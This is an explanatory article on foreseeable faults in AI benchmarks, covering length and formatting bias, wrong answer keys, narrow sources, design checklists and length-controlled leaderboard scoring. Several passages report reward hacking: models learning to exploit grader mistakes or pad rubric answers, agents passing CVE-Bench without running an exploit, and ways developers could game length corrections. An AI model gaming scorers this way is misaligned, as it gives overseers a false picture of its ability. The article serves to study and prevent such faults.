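# Checking an AI benchmark for foreseeable faults: answer length, formatting, disputed answers and narrow sources

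## How a benchmark produces a score, and how the score can reward the wrong behaviour

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure or compare AI models. Most benchmarks for language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) work like a school exam. The model answers a list of questions, called items, then software or a person marks the answers, and the marks are combined into a single score. Researchers cite this score as evidence that a new method works, developers use it to pick which version of a model to release, and buyers use it to choose between products. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes benchmarks as the rulers of AI in both senses, because they measure models and can also dominate what the field does.

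A benchmark's scores can rise or fall for reasons its designers did not intend. A model may gain marks by writing longer answers, or lose them because the marking software misreads its formatting. The answer key may contain mistakes, or list only one answer as correct where informed people disagree. A benchmark presented as global may draw its questions from one country. Designers can check for all four faults in advance because each arises at a known step between the question and the score.

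### One question from start to finish

In this invented example, a public agency wants an AI assistant to answer the public's questions about housing and benefits in several countries. To test candidates, it builds a benchmark of 500 four-option questions and 200 open questions. It grades the open questions with a rubric, a list of criteria that usually carry points. The agency sets a pass mark of 90% on the four-option part, or 450 of the 500 questions. An assistant that reaches this mark may answer the public without staff review.

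One of the 500 items is about a tenant who receives housing benefit and wants to take in a lodger. The question is what she should do first, and the options are (A) do nothing until her yearly review, (B) tell the office that pays the benefit, (C) ask her landlord, or (D) register the lodger with the tax office.

Somebody chose this item from the many that the agency could have used. It came from a government advice page, which is part of the benchmark's source pool, the texts, places, languages and people that supply its items and judgments. Software then puts the item in a prompt, with instructions to reason briefly and finish with the word "Answer" and a letter. The model writes three sentences about how a lodger's rent can count as income, and finishes with B. A short program then does the answer extraction, which means finding the final answer in the model's free text. It searches for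 the word "Answer", copies the letter after it, and compares that letter with the answer key, the list of answers that the benchmark treats as correct. The key also has B, so the item earns one mark. The score is the total number of marks divided by 500.

*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, treats all of these choices as one protocol that evaluators should design deliberately. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) borrows a similar scheme from educational testing and puts two decisions ahead of it: who will use the score and for what, and which capability the benchmark should measure. In the invented case the use is unusually concrete, because somebody who now reads the assistant's answers before they go out will stop doing so.

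An open question follows the same route until the comparison, where a key no longer works because many different answers would be acceptable. Suppose the tenant asks in her own words what she needs to do. The rubric might give 5 points for telling her to notify the benefits office, 3 for telling her to check with the landlord, 1 for advising her to keep a written record and 1 for giving a contact address. A grader decides which criteria the answer meets. The usual rule then adds up the points:

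$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. (Some rubrics also subtract points for harmful content.) An answer that tells the tenant to notify the benefits office and stops there earns 5 out of 10. So does an answer that covers everything else and never mentions the benefits office.

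The grader may be a person or a model judge, meaning a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. Some benchmarks drop the rubric as well and show the judge two answers side by side. They report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a given model's answer.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. By far the most common scoring method was exact comparison with an answer key, which 81.3% of the benchmarks used for at least part of their scoring and 40.7% used for all of it. Model judges appeared in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. The model-judge figure is probably out of date, because by July 2026 the International Network was describing automatic grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI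 systems.

### What the score is supposed to measure

The agency cares much more about whether people will get correct, usable advice than about how often a model picks the right letter. The ability to give such advice is the benchmark's construct, meaning the ability or behaviour that the designers want to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which anyone can measure directly. Nobody can directly measure the ability to give good advice, so a benchmark has to collect behaviour that should go with it.

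Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects what it is meant to measure rather than something else. Bean and colleagues assess it by separating a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but they are warier of treating the same score as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

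So validity is a property of a claim about a score, and the same score can support one claim but not another. A 90% on the agency's four-option questions could be decent evidence that an assistant knows the rules, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody needs to check what the assistant tells a tenant. The professional standards for educational testing, which Liu and colleagues adopt, therefore define validity in terms of proposed uses. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that a full account of validity must also cover the social consequences of using the score.

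A test can fail to measure its construct accurately in two basic ways, by measuring something extra or by leaving part of the construct out. *Unified validity and threats*, a chapter from a textbook on psychological testing, calls these construct misrepresentation and construct underrepresentation.

A benchmark can easily measure something its designers did not intend. GSM8K problems need arithmetic as well as reasoning, and its creators gave their own model a calculator to separate the two. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a subtler case, in which a prompt meant to measure a model's aversion to risk leaves the task unclear, and the model calculates expected values instead. If the researcher states the task more firmly, the prompt may then measure how well the model follows instructions.

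Omissions are harder to see because they don't show up in the results. The same paper criticises studies that let one moral dilemma stand for the whole of ethical reasoning. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar criticism of how the field used its most famous tests. Researchers had come to treat them as measures of general visual or language understanding, although each was a finite collection made in a particular context. Running such a test again doesn't reveal the omission, because a benchmark can return the same score every time and still cover too little of what it is meant to measure (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

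The agency's four-option part has an omission of this sort. A real enquirer often forgets to mention which country she lives in, and a good adviser asks, but a four-option item gives the assistant no chance to do so. The agency nevertheless set its pass mark on this part, which is the easiest to mark. The International Network warns that automating grading can cause such omissions by drawing designers towards whatever a machine can score.

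### Where the four faults enter

The problem of narrow sources arises when the designers select items. If most of the 500 questions came from one country's advice pages, a high score would mainly show knowledge of that country's rules, even if the benchmark's title suggested something broader. Convenience is often the cause. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took their items only from datasets that were readily available, and another 27.0% did so in part. Reused items keep features of their source. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so success on them wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

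Formatting can distort a score at two steps. First, a model may respond badly to the layout of the prompt, and Liu and colleagues note that its low score may then reflect that sensitivity more than the capability being tested. Second, when the answer is extracted, a model can get zero for correct advice because it put its letter in a box, or wrote "she should tell the benefits office" and gave no letter. Meeting a strict output format can also be a test in itself, and 21.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed required some kind of structured output.

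Disputed answers become a problem when the answer key accepts only one of them. Even in the lodger question, a housing adviser could defend C. Some tenancy agreements forbid lodgers, so the tenant should ask her landlord before there is any change to report. If the adviser is plainly right, the key is wrong. If informed people would still disagree after seeing all the facts, the question is a contested item. The scoring program gives C zero in both cases.

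Length affects scores most when answers are marked by a judge or against a rubric. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, and a judge may favour long answers. Length bias is a scoring advantage for longer answers that better content does not explain. It has little effect on the agency's four-option questions, where only the letter counts, but it could distort scores on all 200 open questions.

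When a score is near the pass mark, a few faulty items can decide whether an assistant passes. Suppose an assistant knows the right answer to 455 of the 500 items, but the extraction program misreads eight of those answers. It scores 447, or 89.4%, and fails. A rival knows only 440, but on 12 more items it gives the same outdated answer as the key. It scores 452, passes, and is allowed to work without supervision. Failing the first assistant wastes some of the agency's staff time, but passing the rival sends wrong advice to the public.

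### Why a small bias grows

Eight or twelve items in 500 is about two percentage points. An error of that size matters because developers see the scores and change their models in response. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) observes that the case for a new machine-learning method now rests largely on beating the best existing benchmark score, so developers are always under some pressure to raise their scores. Goodhart's law is the usual name for the danger: a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists gaming and overfitting (building models that exploit quirks of the test data) among the standard complaints against benchmarks.

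Selecting the highest-scoring version of an assistant can reward scoring bias and luck, even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a developer has 20 versions and submits the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of real quality, a scoring bias that favours some versions, and luck. Suppose also that the standard deviation between versions is 1 point for real quality, 0.5 for bias and 1.34 for luck. (The last figure is the ordinary sampling error for 500 independent items at 90%. Versions that fail the same items would differ less.) If the three are independent and roughly normal, the winner should score about 3.3 points above the average version, with about 1.1 points from real quality, 1.9 from luck and 0.3 from bias. Testing on new items would remove the luck, but the 0.3 points from bias would remain because the scoring rule would be the same.

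In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered the same model twice, under different names, on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlapped, so chance could explain the gap, but a developer who could withdraw the lower score would still have ranked above those four models without improving its own. They also found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the leaderboard before it released Llama 4.

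A score shapes a model's behaviour more strongly when it is used to train the model than when it is used to choose between models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scored well. If the scorer makes mistakes in the model's favour, the model learns to produce more answers that trigger them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by training models on rubric scores from a single grader and checking the results with a panel of three stronger ones. Before training, the weaker of the two graders used, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited a criterion in about 10% of its medical judgments, according to the panel's majority. Among the criteria this grader newly credited as training went on, the share that all three panel members rejected rose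 from 39% to 65% in medicine, and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger grader, the share showed no upward trend, but it remained between 15% and 28% across the two subjects.

A rubric that adds up the wrong things can reward worse answers even when the grader applies it accurately. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model on medical questions, using a summed rubric as the reward. The model's score on the kind of criteria it had trained for rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on physician-written criteria that the researchers had kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and its answers became four times as long. (A model judge applied both sets of criteria, so these scores are not doctors' own verdicts.) The cause is the same as in the lodger rubric, on a larger scale. A summed rubric gives fixed points for each criterion,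 however hard it is to meet, so a model trained to maximise the total learns to add easy items, such as a reminder to drink water, which are much easier to produce than a correct decision about who needs an ambulance.

Correcting the scoring rule creates a new target. When Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small model with a penalty on length, its answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open factual questions. They prove that no score computed on a fixed collection of answers, gathered separately from the retrained model, can show whether a correction has removed a bias or only moved it. Checking this requires examining what the model writes after training against the corrected score. The kind of question also matters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change in their experiment,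 so a pass mark like the agency's would not have detected the damage.

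## Writing down the claim and choosing a checklist

Before collecting any items, a benchmark's designers should write down what they want people to conclude from a high score. One sentence is enough if it states what the score will show, about which systems, for which users and for which decision. Liu and colleagues begin their method with similar questions and warn that designers who skip them may choose what is convenient or customary.

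For the invented advice benchmark, the agency's first attempt might be:

> This benchmark measures how well AI models advise the public on housing and benefits.

No result could prove this wrong. It leaves open which countries' rules count, whether the agency is testing a bare model or one with a search tool, how good "well" is, and what anybody will do with the answer. A testable version is longer:

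> If an assistant, set up exactly as the agency would deploy it, gets at least 450 of the 500 four-option questions right, then qualified advisers would accept at least 95% of its answers to adults in the countries the agency serves, so staff can stop reviewing those answers.

The agency can check this claim by giving an assistant that has passed 300 real enquiries that weren't used to build the benchmark, and having advisers judge the answers. If they reject eight or fewer, the claim has good support, because an assistant with a true acceptance rate of only 95% would do that well about 3% of the time. If they reject 30, the claim is almost certainly false for that assistant. A number in between may call for more enquiries. The 90% pass mark and the 95% acceptance rate could both be right if the test questions are harder than ordinary enquiries, but the agency won't know that without checking.

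Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science separates benchmarks that predict a real-world outcome from those that measure an abstract concept. The agency's claim is a prediction, so it needs evidence from outside the test. A more modest claim would need much less evidence: "An assistant that gets 450 right knows the main rules well enough to be worth a trial in which staff review every answer." Once the claim is written down, designers can fix a gap between it and the test by changing either one. For example, the four-option items can't show whether an assistant asks which country an enquirer lives in, so the agency can either add conversations that test this or stop claiming that a pass makes review unnecessary.

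*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of a well-specified scope. The developers of MLCommons's AI Safety v0.5 benchmark defined its use case as an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, in Western Europe or North America. They also described three kinds of user: a typical adult, one with malicious aims but little technical skill, and one at risk of harm. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% had a definition of what they measured, but only 53.4% had any evidence that they measured it.

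### From the claim to the evidence

Evidence-centred benchmark design, the method that Liu and colleagues borrowed from educational testing, connects the claim to the items and the scores. It treats a test as a way to gather evidence about an ability. After settling the intended use, the designers work through five modules:

- The capability module defines the construct and explains why the intended use calls for it.
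- The content module covers the pool of available items and how each could bring out evidence of the construct.
- The adaptation module covers how the items reach the model, including instructions and worked examples in the prompt.
- The assembly module covers which items from the pool go into the test, and whether they are enough.
- The evidence module covers how a response becomes a mark, and how the marks become a score.

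In every module, the designers have to describe their choice, justify it, and support the justification with evidence. The agency could describe its question about the tenant and her lodger as a four-option question from a government advice page. It might justify the question by saying that a tenant who doesn't report a lodger's rent could end up owing money, so a competent adviser has to know the rule. For evidence, it could ask several advisers to answer the question without seeing the key and to explain their answers. If two of them choose C (ask the landlord), the justification is still valid, but the question doesn't yet provide the evidence the agency wanted.

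A benchmark's designers start with its intended use and then write the items. Readers of a score have to reason in the opposite direction, first from the answer letters the model chose to its knowledge of the rules, and then from that knowledge to whether it would give safe advice. More four-option questions of the same kind wouldn't strengthen the second inference.

Liu and colleagues turned the method into a worksheet of 20 questions and applied it to BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, three well-known language benchmarks. They found that the designers described their choices more than they justified them, and gave very little supporting evidence. HELM's designers reused BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from real users, partly to measure social bias, without explaining why those questions would reveal it. SuperGLUE's designers included causal reasoning in a test of general language understanding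 but left the connection implicit. Designers often chose a scoring method because earlier researchers had used it. Liu and colleagues read only the paper that introduced each benchmark, so some of the missing reasons may exist in code or on websites, where a buyer who relied on the paper would not have seen them.

### The main checklists

Evidence-centred design requires designers to explain their choices, but it doesn't supply a list of known faults. Several groups have published such lists, each based on a different idea of what makes a benchmark good.

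Reuel and colleagues drew up 46 practices for designing, implementing, documenting and maintaining benchmarks, based on published work and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. For each practice, a benchmark gets 15 points if it fully meets the criterion, 10 if it partly does, 5 if its developers only acknowledge the issue, and 0 otherwise. At least two of the researchers scored each of 24 benchmarks and then agreed on a result. The benchmarks averaged 10.8 out of 15 for design and 6.2 for implementation. For 14 of them, the developers had neither run the same model more than once nor reported any statistical uncertainty, and for 17 they supplied no easy way to reproduce the published results. MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions, had the lowest overall score, 5.5, while the science test GPQA scored 11.0. Companies had reported results on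 both when launching models, but did not mention the difference in quality.

These scores mostly reflect whether other people can understand, run and maintain a benchmark. Reuel and colleagues didn't assess construct validity because judging it would take experts in each subject. Bean and colleagues focused on it, and their 29 expert reviewers answered a 21-item questionnaire about each of the 445 benchmarks. The questionnaire covered what the benchmark measured, its tasks and scoring rule, and what its authors concluded. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When a second reviewer checked 46 of the papers, agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so small differences between the reported percentages don't mean much.

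From this review they derived eight recommendations, each with its own checklist:

1. Define the phenomenon.
2. Measure only that phenomenon.
3. Choose representative items.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test material in training.
6. Compare models statistically.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the claim to validity.

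Benchmarks for agents, AI systems that use tools and take many steps to finish a task, can fail in further ways. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give a checklist covering task validity (a system can complete the task only if it has the target ability), outcome validity (the scorer accepts only real successes) and reporting. They assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found task-validity problems in seven, outcome-validity problems in seven and weak reporting in all ten. In τ-bench, which tests customer service, 38% of the airline tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The scorer counted these as successes if the database was unchanged, so an agent that did nothing scored 38% and beat one built on GPT-4o.

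Government bodies have since published their own guidance. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for comment. The guide is voluntary and covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's guidance, published in July 2026, closely follows Bean and colleagues' checklist in its advice on validity, but it is for evaluators who run existing tests and doesn't cover building a new one or interpreting the results.

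The table compares how four of these lists cover the faults that concern the agency. "General" means that a careful reader could apply an item to the fault, although the item doesn't name it.

| Checklist | Answer length | Formatting | Wrong or disputed answers | Narrow sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues | General: validate automatic grading | Explicit: test reworded prompts | General: state cultural and value assumptions | Explicit, as disclosure: state the cultural setting and data sources |
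| Bean and colleagues | General: look for confounders in the errors | Explicit: measure the effect of required formats; validate answer extraction | Explicit: verify every item; preserve variation in subjective labels | Explicit for human raters; general for items |
| Zhu and colleagues | General: don't reward listing every possible answer | Explicit: accept equivalent wording; state the required format | Explicit for wrong keys; omits contested items | Omits |
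| International Network | General: check the grader for bias | Explicit: read transcripts for formatting errors | General: inspect items; compare model judges with people | General: use diverse items |

The four lists cover formatting best, probably because misread answers are easy to recognise once somebody reads the output. None of them has an item on whether a longer answer scores higher for the same content, so the agency would have to write its own. For the rest of its benchmark, Bean and colleagues' list is the best starting point. BetterBench would add most if other agencies were to run the test themselves, and Zhu and colleagues' list would become essential if the assistant could also submit forms for people.

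### Whether checklists improve benchmarks

Designers may tick the boxes without doing the work, and Liu and colleagues warn that this could happen even with their own worksheet. Reuel and colleagues concede that developers could raise a BetterBench score by concentrating on easy criteria, because naming a contact person earns as many points as validating an automatic grader. They rightly add that a benchmark that meets only the easy criteria is still better than one that meets none, but that doesn't help a buyer who takes the total as a sign that the grading works.

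McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the weighting in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. Their system, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead a user and 196 ways to reduce the danger. The risk from each failure is its severity multiplied by its likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for reducing it. For example, BenchRisk gives the failure "developers can run the test as often as they like" a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1. Restricting access cuts the likelihood to 0.3, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

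The decimals are expert estimates, though, and the ticks behind them are also uncertain. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions, and overall agreement was again only moderate (0.53). The BenchRisk team also plans to accept developers' statements about their precautions without asking for proof.

McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between BenchRisk and BetterBench scores, but with at most a couple of dozen benchmarks in common, they could easily have missed a modest one. The two systems also reward different things. Reuel and colleagues give credit for access to the test data, which helps researchers reproduce results, while McGregor and colleagues often give credit for keeping the data secret, which stops developers from training on it. A good mark on one list is therefore weak evidence of a good mark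 on another. The agency has more reason than a research group to keep its questions private, because it has to make a decision with its scores.

Zhu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a checklist can improve a benchmark. They used theirs to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security weaknesses in websites. One kind of attack works by making a database pause. The scorer looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere, even if it never ran. This inflated scores by about 33 percentage points. Trial runs, another item on the checklist, exposed a second fault. Agents kept passing a test that involved contacting a forbidden server because they could reach the server directly, without attacking the website. Fixing this lowered success rates by a further 10%.

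This evidence comes from one benchmark, which the checklist's own developers repaired. An equally careful review without a checklist might have found the same faults. Neither these developers nor those of the other checklists compared benchmarks built with a checklist to similar ones built without one. A simple survey wouldn't show whether checklists improve benchmarks, because careful teams are probably more likely both to fill in checklists and to build good tests. The evidence supports using a checklist to direct a search for faults, but not treating a completed one as proof of quality.

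Admitting that a benchmark fails a checklist item can be more useful than ticking every item. *Automating ML for Science*, a benchmark paper from October 2026, goes through Zhu and colleagues' checklist and reports the precautions taken against cheating. It then names its main gap, the lack of a comparison with human researchers, which means the scores can't show whether the agents match people.

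### Making an item checkable

Developers can most easily tick off a checklist item without improving their benchmark when the item asks only for a description. BetterBench gives full marks for automatic grading if developers explain how they validated it and report the results. As worded, this rule would give full marks to a grader that agreed with people on only 60% of answers. To make such an item checkable, designers need to specify a test that produces a number and set a threshold before seeing the result.

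The agency could replace "We validated answer extraction" with "For each assistant, a member of staff reads 300 randomly chosen responses, and the program must have extracted the right letter from all 300." If the program's true error rate were 1%, or five items in a 500-item test, it would pass this check only about 5% of the time. The agency checks each assistant separately because the program's error rate may depend on the assistant's style. If the agency finds an error, it corrects the program and draws a fresh 300 responses. The International Network says that tuning a test on the same data that supplies the final results is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

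The threshold should depend on the claim. A pass mark needs a stricter threshold than a comparison between assistants whose scores are far apart. Setting the threshold early removes the temptation to relax it after a favourite assistant narrowly fails. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their experiments and even draft the results report before they start working with the model.

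Some items can never be measured with a number. For example, someone has to judge whether "good advice" should include telling a tenant about her landlord's rights, and the agency can only record who decided, what they considered and who disagreed.

A benchmark shouldn't pass the check just because no agent has cheated on it so far, since a later agent still could. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports that several agents completed tasks honestly even though the tasks contained shortcuts to a high score. The paper also calls for a new audit whenever the task, the scorer, the software that runs the test or the scoring rule changes.

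Changes outside the benchmark can also make an earlier check out of date. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of 46 web-browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, since its release, lowering one leading agent's measured success by 28 percentage points. The agency's benchmark has a similar weakness. When a government changes its benefit rules, the extraction program will still read the letters correctly, but somebody will have to check the answer key again.

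## Longer and better-formatted answers in head-to-head comparisons

Designers have to write their own test for length bias, because the four checklists don't include one. The test matters most for head-to-head comparisons, which have no answer key. In the invented example, two assistants have both passed the agency's four-option test. To choose between them, the agency has a model judge compare their answers to the 200 open questions, and one gets a win rate of 58%. Its answers are also 50% longer than the other's, so the agency needs to know how much of the 58% comes from length.

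### Testing whether length changes the win rate

The simplest test has one model answer the same questions three times: once as normal, once when told to be concise, and once when told to give as much detail as possible. The tester compares the three win rates against the same opponent. If they differ widely, a developer could raise the model's score by adding a sentence to the prompt.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) ran this test on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions typical of what people ask a chatbot. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each of a model's answers with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself. It scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.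 Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7% to 24.4% when told to give more detail, well above the 15.8% that one version of GPT-4 scored with the normal prompt. These models and this judge are long out of date, but the test works just as well with current ones.

A large swing doesn't prove length bias, because a model that tries to be concise may drop something the reader needed, and the judge would then be right to mark the answer down. To separate the two explanations, the tester also needs pairs of answers that differ in length but not in content.

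### Estimating the win rate at equal length

Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval by asking what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They estimated this with logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from several influences. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the model's answer is

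$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_m\tanh(\Delta_x/s)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and zero into 50%.

The model term is the difference in general strength between the two models. In the length term, $\Delta_x$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences, and $\phi_m$ is the effect of extra length on this model's chances of winning. The tanh function levels off, so an answer two standard deviations longer than the baseline's gains only about a quarter more from its length than an answer one standard deviation longer. The instruction term allows for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. In it, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction,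 and the $\psi$ values reflect how strongly each model's results depend on that difficulty.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions:

$$\text{corrected win rate}=100\times\text{average over }x\text{ of }\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)$$

Suppose two models are equally good, so the model and instruction terms are zero, and $\phi_m$ is 0.8. If the first model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is $0.8\times\tanh(1)$, or about 0.61. The judge then prefers the longer answer $\sigma(0.61)$, or about 65%, of the time. Setting the length term to zero returns the prediction to 50%. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, so their corrected win rates still add up to 100%.

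On the real benchmark, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which gave short answers, rose 20 places on the leaderboard as its score increased from 15.8% to 30.2%. Three open models with answers about twice as long each fell eight places.

The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer can keep the answers that are much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters, though anyone who read a few of the answers would notice. The cut answers lose, but the regression attributes their losses to their short length and predicts that the model would do well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one was 25.9%. They then added regularisation, a penalty that keeps $\phi_m$ small unless the data strongly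 support a larger value, so that the regression attributes bad results to the model term first. This lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

Padding every answer is harder to detect. The regression estimates $\phi_m$ by comparing instructions where the model's answer was much longer than the baseline's with instructions where the lengths were closer. If a developer made every answer longer by about the same amount, the length differences would barely vary, and the regression could attribute most of the advantage from length to the model term. So a tester should check how much the length differences vary before trusting the corrected score.

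Dubois and colleagues also tried two simpler corrections. The length-normalised win rate is the raw win rate divided by a function of the average difference in length. The length-balanced win rate is calculated by averaging separately over answers longer than the baseline's and answers shorter than the baseline's, then giving the two averages equal weight.

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena rankings | Variation across the three prompts | Points gained by cutting bad answers |
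|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled (regression) | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced method is easy to cheat because a small group of answers can decide half the score. If only ten of a model's 805 answers are longer than the baseline's, those ten count as much as the other 795.

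The third column is better evidence for the regression than the second. The rise in correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 is based on 38 models and could be chance (p = 0.07). In addition, Chatbot Arena's rankings weren't corrected for length at the time, so matching them more closely doesn't show that the bias has gone.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Chatbot Arena, published rankings that controlled for style as well as length. The method, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, set out in full, extends the leaderboard's usual Bradley-Terry model. That model gives each AI model a strength $\beta$ and predicts that A beats B with probability $\sigma(\beta_A-\beta_B)$. Style control adds the differences in style between the two answers:

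$$P(\text{A beats B})=\sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1z_1+\gamma_2z_2+\gamma_3z_3+\gamma_4z_4\big)$$

The four $z$ values cover length, headers, bold text and lists. The last three come from Markdown, the simple markup that chat programs turn into formatted text. Each $\gamma$ is the effect of one feature on the vote, and the ranking uses only the $\beta$ values. For length, Li and colleagues divide the difference between the two answers' lengths by their total length. An answer of 520 tokens (words or parts of words) against one of 500 gets a value of 0.02, while 40 against 20 gets 0.33.

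All models share the same $\gamma$ values, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model. A developer who pads every answer equally would gain less with shared values, because votes on other models also determine the size of the correction. But the method assumes that length helps every model to the same degree.

Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

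In April 2025 the leaderboard, by then called LMArena and now Arena, added emoji and tone to the regression. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes using a language model to sort the tone of each conversation's answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Even when the regression left out formatting, a positive tone had a strong positive coefficient, and neutral and negative tones had a penalty. In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. When the regression included tone, emoji and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7, which has a more restrained tone, rose.

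Style is hard to separate from content. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. A cheerful or neutral reply to "roast me" doesn't do what the user asked, so at least part of the regression's tone effect is a difference in quality.

Arena still uses style control. Arena's *FAQ* describes it as part of the rating system, and LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the scores, lists the text leaderboard of 28 October 2026 with style control as the default view. However, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says the search leaderboard went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores by default in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two new biases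 in these votes, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model the user had been chatting with, and Arena added a feature to the regression for each. A benchmark that borrows this method should therefore estimate the effects again from its own comparisons.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers a second leaderboard based on human votes, where answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won only 20% of the time and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Formatting also mattered. OpenAI's o3 often answered without Markdown, and controlling for Markdown alone moved it from ninth place to fifth. Its original rank partly reflected an output setting that any user could change with an instruction.

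### Why studies of model judges disagree

Two studies seem to contradict each other on whether model judges favour longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a clear preference in three of five judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost none in any of 21 judges.

Soumik tested AI judges on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was meant to be a padded version of the other, with more words but no new facts. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter one, so an unbiased judge should score about zero. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. With only 50 pairs, chance could produce scores of up to about 0.28 in either direction, so only the scores for Llama 3.3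 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly different from zero.

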